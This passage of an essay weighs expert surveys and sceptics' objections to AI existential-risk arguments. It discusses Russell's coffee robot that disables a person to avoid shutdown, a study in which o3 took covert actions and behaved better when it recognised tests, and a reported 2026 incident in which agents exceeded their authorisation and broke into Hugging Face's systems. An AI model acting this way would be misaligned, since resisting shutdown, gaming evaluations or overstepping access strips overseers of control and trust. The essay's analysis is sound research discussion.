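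Public testimony is an even less reliable way to count these experts. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the series, found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. A sceptical organisation could just as easily interview twelve engineers who are not worried.

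### How many researchers know the arguments

None of these surveys tested respondents on the risk arguments. The closest AI Impacts came was asking how much thought they had given to the social impacts of AI. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the survey explained as having a particular interest in the subject. People who had given it a lot or a great deal of thought gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. But respondents were rating themselves, and "social impacts" could mean unemployment as easily as extinction.

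Field's survey of 111 people asked about specific ideas. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he approached had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge. Field was in that fellowship when he ran the survey. His sample included only eight to ten safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship, so they had chosen to work on AI risk and had been through the same programme.

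Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. For instrumental convergence, 63% had at most heard of the idea, 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The abstract's statement that only 21% had "heard of" it is wrong.) Respondents were more familiar with the alignment problem, the general difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue human values, which 47% knew fairly well or well. For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 23% knew the idea fairly well or well.

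These numbers make the field look less familiar with safety ideas than it is. Of the same people, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, or knew only its name. An expert can also understand an idea without knowing what safety researchers call it. Just over half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Fewer than half as many knew that term well.

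Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was -0.23, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 5%. Field writes that unfamiliarity correlates "strongly" with lower concern, but a correlation of -0.23 is too weak to justify that word.

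The safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. They knew the safety concepts well, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Because the correlation is weak, these eight people, who are far from the rest on both measures, can change it a lot. Their position reflects who joins a safety fellowship, and it is poor evidence of how a typical machine learning researcher would respond to the same material.

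Some respondents knew the ideas and still rejected key claims. Among the 21% familiar with instrumental convergence (about 23 people), 29% agreed that future AI systems "will be tools without their own goals or drives", compared with 41% of those less familiar. That 29% is about seven people, and at the 41% rate it would have been nine or ten, so the difference is only two or three people. The gap was wider for scalable oversight. Only 15% of those who knew the idea thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is about four people.

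Field's survey found about seven experts who say they know one of the central ideas but deny that AI systems will have goals of their own. That is too few to estimate how common such people are. But if the seven were right about what they knew, the finding refutes the claim that nobody who understands the arguments rejects them. If only 1% of the nearly 20,000 authors on AI Impacts' list both understood the arguments and rejected them, that group alone would include about 200 informed sceptics.

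Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, and that clearer communication would help. In a related test, he gave each respondent one of four short readings at random: a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither advanced AI nor extinction. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Those who read about the risks became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

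This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per text. An experiment that small could detect only a large change of mind, and few people change their minds that much about the future of humanity after five minutes of reading.

### What a longer conversation adds

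In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. This comes closer to what Hale wants than a list of technical terms does, because every interviewee heard the arguments, whatever they had read before. An interviewer can also find out whether someone has misunderstood a premise, and can give the usual reply to an objection and hear how the expert responds.

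For his later survey, Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections, and turned nine of these into the statements that his respondents rated. The claims that AI is too far away to worry about and that we can always switch it off therefore came from researchers who had just heard the case for the risk, and were not caricatures invented by a concerned author.

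Someone who hears an argument in a conversation has still not studied it. The interviewees had to respond on the spot to someone who had prepared, so they may have given the first objection that came to mind or agreed out of politeness. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing. That suggests a more mundane explanation for some of the unfamiliarity that Field found. Many of the risk arguments first appeared in books and essays by philosophers and independent writers, and a researcher who keeps up with the papers in her own field could easily miss them.

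### The engagement filter

People who accept the risk arguments often say that critics haven't engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell examined this kind of complaint in his essay *But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?* He argued that the people who engage most deeply with an argument will tend to believe it even if it is bad, because those who find it implausible stop studying it (the engagement filter).

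Suppose 100 experts read an introduction to the risk arguments. Eighty find it unconvincing and stop there. The other 20 read on, and 18 of them end up convinced. A defender of the arguments can then cite the 90% acceptance rate among experts who studied them, while a critic can cite the 18% rate among all the experts who encountered them, and both figures are accurate.

Even if only a third of the remaining readers give up at each of four steps in an argument, only about 20 out of 100 finish it. Giving up can be reasonable. Carlsmith's argument needs all of its premises, so someone who has good grounds for thinking the first one false doesn't need to read about the fourth. Few physicists read a proposal for a perpetual motion machine to the end, but nobody thinks the inventor's friends are better judges of it because they did.

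The filter doesn't show that the arguments are bad either. The same numbers could arise if the arguments were sound but read like science fiction in the first two pages. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often experts would stop reading if the arguments were unsound. Suppose 80% would stop after the introduction to a sound argument and 90% after the introduction to an unsound one. Stopping is then only 1.125 times as likely if the argument is unsound, so an expert's lack of interest is almost no evidence against it. The opinion of an expert who had studied the argument in detail might be much stronger evidence.

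In principle, an experiment could separate the two explanations. Someone could pay the 80 experts who stopped reading to study the remaining arguments. If 70 of them were convinced, the arguments would be persuasive even to people not inclined to believe them, and the original 20 would just have been more patient. If only five were convinced, belief among the original 20 would mostly reflect who had chosen to continue. Field's random readings were a very small version of this experiment, and Gates's interviews were a longer one without a comparison group. Even a clear result would show only whether the arguments persuade people, and unsound arguments can be persuasive too.

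Philosophy of religion shows how strong such a filter can be. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, about 15% accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists know the arguments for God's existence far better than their colleagues, but few atheists would change their minds on hearing these numbers. The obvious explanation is that religious people are more likely to spend a career on the subject.

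A concerned AI researcher might object that people usually acquire a religion in childhood, long before they study the arguments for it, whereas hardly anyone grows up believing that AI will destroy humanity. The objection has some merit, since someone who became worried because of the arguments is better evidence for them than someone who was worried first and then looked for arguments. But the difference from religion is one of degree, because some people come to AI safety already interested in disasters or world-changing technology. Hale would learn more from whether a researcher's interest or her belief came first than from how many years she has spent in the field.

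The filter also removes people who study the arguments and come to reject them. A safety researcher who decides after two years that the arguments fail has little reason to stay, and may move to other work in machine learning. A later survey of safety researchers will miss her and count only the colleagues who still agree. Her opinion would be more useful to Hale than that of almost anyone who stayed, because she rejected the arguments despite working among people who believed them. For the same reason, he should also look for researchers who set out to refute the arguments and ended up worried.

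### Whether the arguments are a biased sample too

An expert who got past the filter and read everything might still have a distorted picture. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that selection affects the arguments as well as the people. A small, intelligent community has spent years working out reasons to expect a catastrophe, while hardly anyone has worked as hard on reasons not to expect one. A reader will therefore find more and better arguments for the risk than against it, even if the skeptics are right.

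If there were ten good arguments to find on each side, and a hundred people looked for arguments for the risk while five looked for arguments against it, the published literature might contain nine for and two against. A fair-minded expert who read all eleven and simply weighed them would end up worried. She ought to correct for the eight arguments against the risk that nobody had looked hard enough to find, but she couldn't know what they were or how strong they were.

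Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed Sempere's argument, and he has a good case. Selection can explain why someone wrote an argument down, but it can't make a premise false. If Hale has examined a premise and found it well supported, the number of people who were trying to support it matters much less. Not everyone in that community went looking for bad news, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became Bensinger's institute to bring about superhuman AI sooner, and later changed his mind. Many people in machine learning, a far larger field than AI safety, also have careers or companies that would benefit if the arguments were refuted. If the arguments contained a simple mistake, one of those thousands of people could have built a reputation by pointing it out.

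That last reply is weaker than it seems, because the same filter applies. A researcher who thinks the risk arguments are silly will rarely spend six months on a careful refutation, since colleagues who share her opinion don't need convincing and machine learning conferences don't solicit such papers. So the lack of a decisive published rebuttal is some evidence that no easy rebuttal exists, but not much evidence that there is no good one.

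Sempere's point is strongest for arguments that depend on judgement at every step, where an able advocate can make each premise sound likely and a reader can't check any of them against data. It is weaker when the evidence is a result that anyone can reproduce, whatever they hope to find, such as the tomato-watering agent that put a bucket over its head.

### A practical test of engagement

Hale can't use vocabulary to decide who has studied the arguments, because some people understand an idea without knowing its name and others know the name and little else. He can't use years in the field either, because of the filter. What he can do is ask each expert to do four things:

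1. Set out the main argument, premise by premise, in a form that its defenders would accept.
2. Say which premise she rejects, and roughly how probable she thinks it is.
3. Give the best reply she knows to her own objection, and explain why it doesn't persuade her.
4. Describe something she could observe in the next few years that would change her estimate.

The third request is the most revealing. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. The standard reply is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a capable one might behave well until nobody could stop it. Someone who has never heard this reply has not engaged with the arguments, however many papers she has published. Someone who knows the reply and has an answer to it passes, even if her answer turns out to be wrong. She might say that developers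 can train systems to accept shutdown, and that resistance would show up first in systems too weak to succeed.

Concerned experts should take the same test in reverse. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 30% should be able to state the sceptics' best objection in terms a sceptic would recognise, and say what would lower her estimate. She fails if her only explanation for their disagreement is that they haven't read enough.

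However, a judge who thinks that nobody could understand the argument and still reject it will find fault with any sceptic's summary. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way around this called the ideological Turing test, in which people try to state their opponents' view so well that a judge can't tell them from real believers. Hale could ask Maria Lund for a one-page statement of the case for existential risk, mix it with pages by three researchers who accept that case, and send all four to a concerned expert without names. If the expert can't pick out Lund's page, Lund understands the argument well enough for her 1% to count as an informed opinion, even if she has never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence".

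## Sorting the reasons that informed sceptics give

When Peter Hale asks well-known sceptics which premise they reject, he gets a different answer from almost every one. Most of their objections fall under Carlsmith's four premises, about capability, goals, power and society's response. Some sceptics deny two or three of these premises. Others object mainly to how much attention the subject gets.

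### Whether people will build human-level AI

In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, called large language models very limited and denied that they are a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). These models, today's leading AI technology, learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of the physical world to anticipate what happens next, and he is developing an architecture called JEPA to learn one. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he also objects that language models spend the same amount of computation on every response and can't think at length about a hard problem.

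Developers have largely removed those last two limits. The "reasoning" models that OpenAI introduced in late 2024 write out long working before they answer, and they usually write more on hard problems. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. The Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has built up, except in those two fields.

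The exception is important because mathematics and software make up a large part of AI research. Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that an AI system could be dangerous without matching every human ability. If it could do AI research as well as the best people, its owners could run hundreds of thousands of copies, which could work on whatever it still did badly, including robotics.

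LeCun also disputes how AI will reach human level more than whether it will. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* discusses slides in which he grants that machines will eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. Digital Watch reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through architectures other than language models. Since Carlsmith's deadline was 2070, Hale should count LeCun as accepting most of the first premise. If LeCun is right about language models, the danger will come later and from a different kind of system.

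Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is harder to place. In late September 2026 an interviewer suggested to him that he found the concept of superintelligence absurd. Cerf (2026) reports in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that he called it "not absurd" but "a science-fiction term", and one that does harm when it dominates public debate. That may be true, but Hale can't tell from it which premise is false. Bengio's answer to people who say that machines lack "true" intelligence applies here too. The risk depends on what a system can achieve, whatever we call it and however it works.

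### Whether AI systems will have dangerous goals

LeCun's main objection has hardly changed since 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Orangutans are intelligent, LeCun points out, but they live mostly alone and don't try to dominate one another. He thinks a machine would want power only if someone built that desire into it.

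In an online argument reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but it has a button that disables her. If the reward is 1 and there is a 5% chance that she switches it off, the robot's expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves her alone and 1 if it presses the button. So it presses the button, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, and it would still do so if the chance were one in a million.

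LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a robot without safeguards. He is right within the example, because if the designers subtract 10 points for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth −9 and the robot leaves her alone. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but manufacturers fit brakes. He added that developers could change the objective whenever a machine misbehaved, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power.

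Their real disagreement is about whether developers can think of all the penalties they need. As an example of people correcting an objective, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks once it saw the problems. Russell replied that Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which was exactly the mistake LeCun thought only a fool would make. Facebook did make the mistake and then correct it, but its software could not resist the correction. The *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* mostly agrees with Russell and Bengio and allows that LeCun and Zador made some good points, but finds the whole exchange confused.

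By August 2025 LeCun was describing his solution as "objective-driven AI", meaning systems that can act only to achieve the goals we give them, within hardwired guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists his examples, which include submission to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. An engineer might be able to program the knife rule, but nobody can write a formula for empathy, so a system would have to learn it from examples. LeCun himself said in 2019 that part of the objective would need to be trainable.

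Bengio points out in reply that engineers design how a deep learning system learns, but not the behaviour that results, which is too complex for them to rule out unwanted aims by inspection. He also expects trouble when a goal is hard to reach within the rules, because a capable system may find a solution that obeys the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose, as a good legal team does for a company.

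In July 2026 OpenAI's agents acted outside their authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts against the claim that AI systems will remain passive tools. LeCun responded that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and that they got out because the developers had designed the barriers around them badly (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He considers such incidents "totally preventable".

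If he is right, the incident is poor evidence that AI systems develop aims of their own. It better supports Russell's point that people give capable systems instructions that have unintended consequences. It also weakens LeCun's 2019 argument, which relied on developers being competent enough to add adequate safeguards. LeCun can still reply that engineers fixed the fatal faults in early cars and jetliners too. That comparison holds as long as AI accidents are small enough for developers to learn from them.

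Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, made a more technical case in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argue that parents usually pass on their values without being able to see inside a child's brain, and that AI developers have far more control because they can read and alter every number in the system. Standard training adjusts all those numbers towards the behaviour that developers reward, so a secret plan that didn't improve performance would tend to disappear. Developers can also run the same system through thousands of invented situations. Because human writing is full of moral judgements, a model that learns from it should pick up human values early, before it can do much damage. Belrose and Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, so their position is close to Maria Lund's.

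People can read a model's numbers without understanding them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, warn about "interpretability illusions", plausible but misleading accounts of what happens inside a model. Also, a system that behaves well only because it expects a test earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, supports both sides. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions against its instructions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Belrose and Pope would predict such a large fall. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement. They couldn't tell how much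 of the improvement would remain outside the laboratory.

### Whether AI systems could gain decisive power

David Thorstad's objection to the step from "power is useful" to "AI will seek power" came up earlier. His older paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, disputes the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to increase its own intelligence would become better at increasing it, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Thorstad replies that good ideas get harder to find. The semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density at the same pace. Faster thinking also helps little when running experiments and building factories take as long as before. In games such as chess, enormous increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in skill.

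Unlike better chips, better AI systems could themselves do the research that leads to further improvements. Suppose that each time an AI system doubles in ability, the amount of research done per month doubles too, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second. Thorstad's evidence therefore makes an intelligence explosion less likely without ruling it out.

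The evidence on whether AI speeds up technical work has changed quickly. In 2025 METR, which measures AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early that year. METR's attempt to study tools from late 2025 failed because some developers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Their reluctance makes it hard to argue that AI is useless for software research. It doesn't show how much AI now speeds up AI research, since shortages of computing power may still hold that research back, as Thorstad expects.

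The economist Robin Hanson has argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about sudden takeover since 2008. He expects AI to improve through many small advances at many firms, so that no single system gets far ahead of the rest. He thinks a sudden takeover is very unlikely because one system would have to discover a much better way of improving itself than anyone else had, acquire its own aims, and do both without its owners noticing. LeCun argued similarly in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many fields and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. So far several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, which fits Hanson's view.

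However, Hanson doesn't expect humans to stay in charge forever. He thinks machines will eventually do most of the work and hold most of the power, with values that differ from ours. He regards them as our descendants, and notes that the values of our biological descendants would also drift away from ours. In the meantime, humans could live on their investments, protected by law. Although Hanson is often listed as a sceptic, his forecast will alarm someone who thinks that humans losing control of the future would be a catastrophe.

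In reply to the part about law, Bengio argues that agreements between two parties last only while neither can be confident of defeating the other. By that argument, property rights would protect retired humans only as long as the machines had reasons to respect them. Hanson can answer that the machines would need secure property among themselves, and that robbing one group of owners would frighten the rest. History has examples both of powerful groups respecting weaker owners' property and of their seizing it.

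Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the step from intelligence to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that human brains have barely changed in thousands of years, but technology has made us vastly more powerful, and AI is one more technology that people can use. They doubt that a machine could do much better than skilled people with good tools at many real-world tasks, such as forecasting political events, because chance limits what anyone can achieve.

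Swoboda and colleagues take the opposite view. They adopt Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and infer that it could raise money, manipulate people and get into military networks without anyone's permission. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a mind can exceed us by that much in the domains that confer power, and the definition is no evidence that one can. Experiments could help settle this, at least for single skills. Bengio cites one in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary humans when it had personal information about the people it was arguing with.

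### Whether society would respond in time

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that society will have time to adapt. After researchers invent a method, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work around them. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, because owners gained little until they redesigned the whole building. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and legal liability slow adoption further. Meanwhile, companies and governments can apply familiar protections, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. An AI system would have to prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone let it run major operations.

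The slow spread of AI through the economy in 2025 and 2026 supports them. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, many of the workers used chatbots, but their average pay and hours had not measurably changed.

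This is stronger evidence about jobs than about loss of control. An AI company can use its latest model in its own research before hospitals adopt it, and software developers have been among the quickest to change how they work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also acted without waiting for permission to handle more consequential tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that one break-in is a familiar kind of security failure, which better access controls can prevent.

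Their position has narrowed since they published it. In a joint statement of November 2025 with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years, they agreed that the alignment problem is still unsolved and that "strong" general AI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the near future. They still doubt that this will happen soon. So they and the concerned experts who signed the statement disagree more about when such a system will exist than about what it would do.

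Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument from popular writing, which they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to build it, let it stop depending on them for energy and chips, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off, and we could refuse at each point. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version of the first refusal is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he meant the risk from human misuse.

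Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints come too late, because a superintelligence would expect us to try them and prepare. They take more seriously the option of not building one. That would require people to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and competitors to hold back together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works, called for a six-month pause, and no leading company joined it. But by the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were talking about slowing down, which makes it more plausible that developers will recognise danger in time. It is less clear that every competitor would agree to stop.

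Another popular argument is that AI can't cause a catastrophe without human frailty (carelessness, greed or malice), so we should work on those faults and needn't spend much on takeover scenarios. LeCun reasons similarly when he blames the Hugging Face break-in on the people who designed and supervised the system. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we can't prevent the worst mistakes without studying which ones would lead to a takeover. And if every human error counts as frailty, the claim that a catastrophe requires frailty is trivially true. Nuclear accidents also require human error, but engineers still need to study meltdowns.

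### Objections to how much attention the risk gets

Some criticisms could be correct even if the risk were high. In a 2024 post, Thorstad argued that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI already does and lets technology companies pose as responsible. *Nature* and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru have made similar complaints. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, but find little evidence for these complaints. Interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown alongside interest in extinction risk. In 2024 the governor of California signed several laws against current harms such as deepfakes, and vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophes.

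Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it distracts from other problems. He replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to be quiet so that the public can think about child labour. He says he would see his critics' point if they could show that an AI catastrophe was impossible. Hale should put this objection aside when he estimates the risk, because a warning can distract people whether or not it is true.

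Bengio's general reply is that with stakes this high, we should have very strong evidence before we conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Some critics call this Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however tiny its probability. Bengio answers that AI researchers' median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, which is not tiny. That is a good reason to spend money on safety, and Lund would accept it at 1%, but Hale can't use it to decide whether to believe 1% or 20%.

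### Katja Grace's gaps

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has written one of the best lists of objections, though she is not a sceptic in the same sense as the others. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces the case to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and such systems would be able to take control of the future. Grace then looks for gaps in the reasoning. She doubts that disaster is overwhelmingly likely but still takes the risk seriously, and she says that somebody may be able to fill a given gap, or may already have done so.

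One gap in the argument is that "goal-directed" can describe very different systems. A perfect maximiser, which always chooses whatever best serves its goal, has a reason to control everything that could affect that goal. A thermostat also has a goal of sorts, but it doesn't seek wider control. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules of the form "if this, do that". It would tidy the house reliably without looking for clever new ways to keep it tidy. Businesses would pay for some independence because it saves them work, but a system that pursued its goal too zealously would cause trouble for its owner long before it threatened the world. For the same reason, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

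She also questions whether a small error in an AI system's values would be fatal. People's values differ, and most of us don't think it a catastrophe when somebody else has influence over the future. Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one ingredient, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin everything. Grace replies that you could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they write down values from memory, whereas learning from examples tends to produce smaller errors. She sees an important exception in systems that understand their situation and only pretend to share our values. Training might accidentally produce such a system, and its real values could be almost anything.

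An AI system also needs long-term goals before it has much reason to take over the world. Someone who cares only about winning her current chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon acquiring property. LeCun made much the same point in 2019 when he said that the coffee robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. Russell's robot is still dangerous until then.

Events since 2022 have weakened part of her case. She described one possible future in which most AI systems passively turn an input into an output, but companies have instead worked hard to build agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Her case about values looks stronger, since language models have learned to discuss human morality in fine detail. It is less clear whether they act on it under pressure, as the Apollo experiment shows.

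None of this counts against the arguments that don't require AI systems to have bad goals. *ASI existential risk* says that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find rogue AI implausible.

### Whether scattered objections are weaker evidence

Three sceptics might consider an argument with three premises: people will build powerful AI, it will have bad goals, and society will fail to stop it. An engineer denies only the first, a safety researcher only the second, and a political scientist only the third. If they vote on the premises separately, each premise passes by two to one, and together the premises imply the conclusion. If they vote on the conclusion itself, all three reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it also arises on panels of judges.

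The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose each sceptic gives a probability of 10% to the premise she denies and 90% to each of the others, always assuming that the earlier premises hold.

| | Powerful AI | Bad goals | Society fails | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| Safety researcher | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Political scientist | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
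| Average | 63% | 63% | 63% | 8% |

Multiplying the three averages gives a risk of 25%, three times as high as any of the sceptics' own estimates. A concerned expert could therefore refute each sceptic by citing the other two and arrive at a risk that all three reject.

Hale can do better by asking who knows most about each premise. In the table, each sceptic denies the premise in her own field. If he trusts each of them completely within her field and ignores her elsewhere, he multiplies three estimates of 10% and gets 0.1%. Suppose instead that the engineer expects powerful AI soon but trusts governments to handle it, the political scientist expects governments to fail but thinks the AI's goals will be harmless, and the safety researcher expects dangerous goals but thinks powerful AI is far away. Each then gives 90% to the premise she knows best, and the same method gives 73%. So three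 sceptics with identical totals can be strong evidence against the conclusion or, on this rule, evidence for it.

Some of the real sceptics argue from within their own field, and others draw on other fields. Belrose and Pope work on machine learning and deny the premise about what training produces. Hanson is an economist who objects on grounds of competition and growth. But Thorstad is a philosopher who relies on economic data, and Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who make a claim about institutions and economic history. None of them is the only authority on the premise in question. LeCun has no more authority on training methods than Bengio, so Hale would be wrong to let either of them settle the question.

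A concerned expert might say it is suspicious that sceptics give such different reasons. If a mathematical proof contains an error, competent readers who study it should agree on where the error is. When critics agree only that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps they disliked it first and looked for a reason afterwards. The expert might also say that if one objection were clearly fatal, the other sceptics would have adopted it by now.

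This would be a good argument if the case for AI risk were a proof, but each of its premises is a judgement about the future. If an argument has four independent premises, each 70% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 24%, even though no single step contains a mistake. Reasonable critics will disagree about which step is weakest, so Hale should expect some scatter in the objections to any long argument that is doubtful in several places. Some sceptics also distrust long theoretical arguments altogether, whatever the premises. The arguments for the risk are scattered too, as AI Impacts' list of ten shows, and few people think this discredits them.

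A single development is less likely to refute scattered objections than a shared one. If every sceptic had relied on the claim that language models can't do mathematics, they would all have lost their case in 2025. People who give unrelated reasons have also probably done at least some of their own thinking, whereas a shared objection may have spread from one influential person. Four compatible doubts would together lower the product of the premises' probabilities, but Hale can't add up objections that conflict, because they can't all be right. For example, if AI spreads slowly because it is a disappointing technology, that supports Narayanan and Kapoor but undermines Hanson's expectation that machines will end up doing most of the work.

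Scattered reasons would be more worrying if they came from one person, so Hale can check what an expert does after events remove one of her objections. In 2019 LeCun said there was no hint of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines, so arguing about their safety was like debating the sex of angels. In talks in 2023 he said that language models couldn't be made controllable, but in Seoul he said that developers can tune them not to give dangerous answers. His views on the technology have changed a good deal, but his estimate of the risk has stayed near zero, perhaps because his main argument, that people can design safe objectives, never depended on the others. Some concerned experts have also kept their conclusion while changing their reasons. They first feared that programmers would write down the wrong goal, and later that training would produce a goal nobody wrote. Bengio, however,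 changed his conclusion. In the 2019 debate he agreed with LeCun that autonomous, intelligent machines were "not for tomorrow", but after ChatGPT exceeded his expectations he became one of the most prominent people warning about them.

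## Checking whether debate and forecasting results separate the two sides

If sceptics and concerned experts disagree because they misunderstand each other, a long, well-run debate should bring them closer. If one camp has a better sense of where AI is going, more of its predictions should come true. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried both tests, which gives Peter Hale some evidence that doesn't depend on his own reading of the arguments.

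### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in the risks under discussion, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists, and everyone debated and forecast again. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument, but the accuracy prize can have done little to improve forecasts about extinction by 2100, because nobody can score them for decades.

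The two groups finished far apart. Karger and colleagues reported that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. For a catastrophe from AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg and colleagues say that neither group persuaded the other much.

The specialists were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, although the gap was much wider for AI. For all causes together, the specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%, according to the institute's research director in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Some of the gap on AI may therefore come from a general difference in how likely the two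 groups think disasters are.

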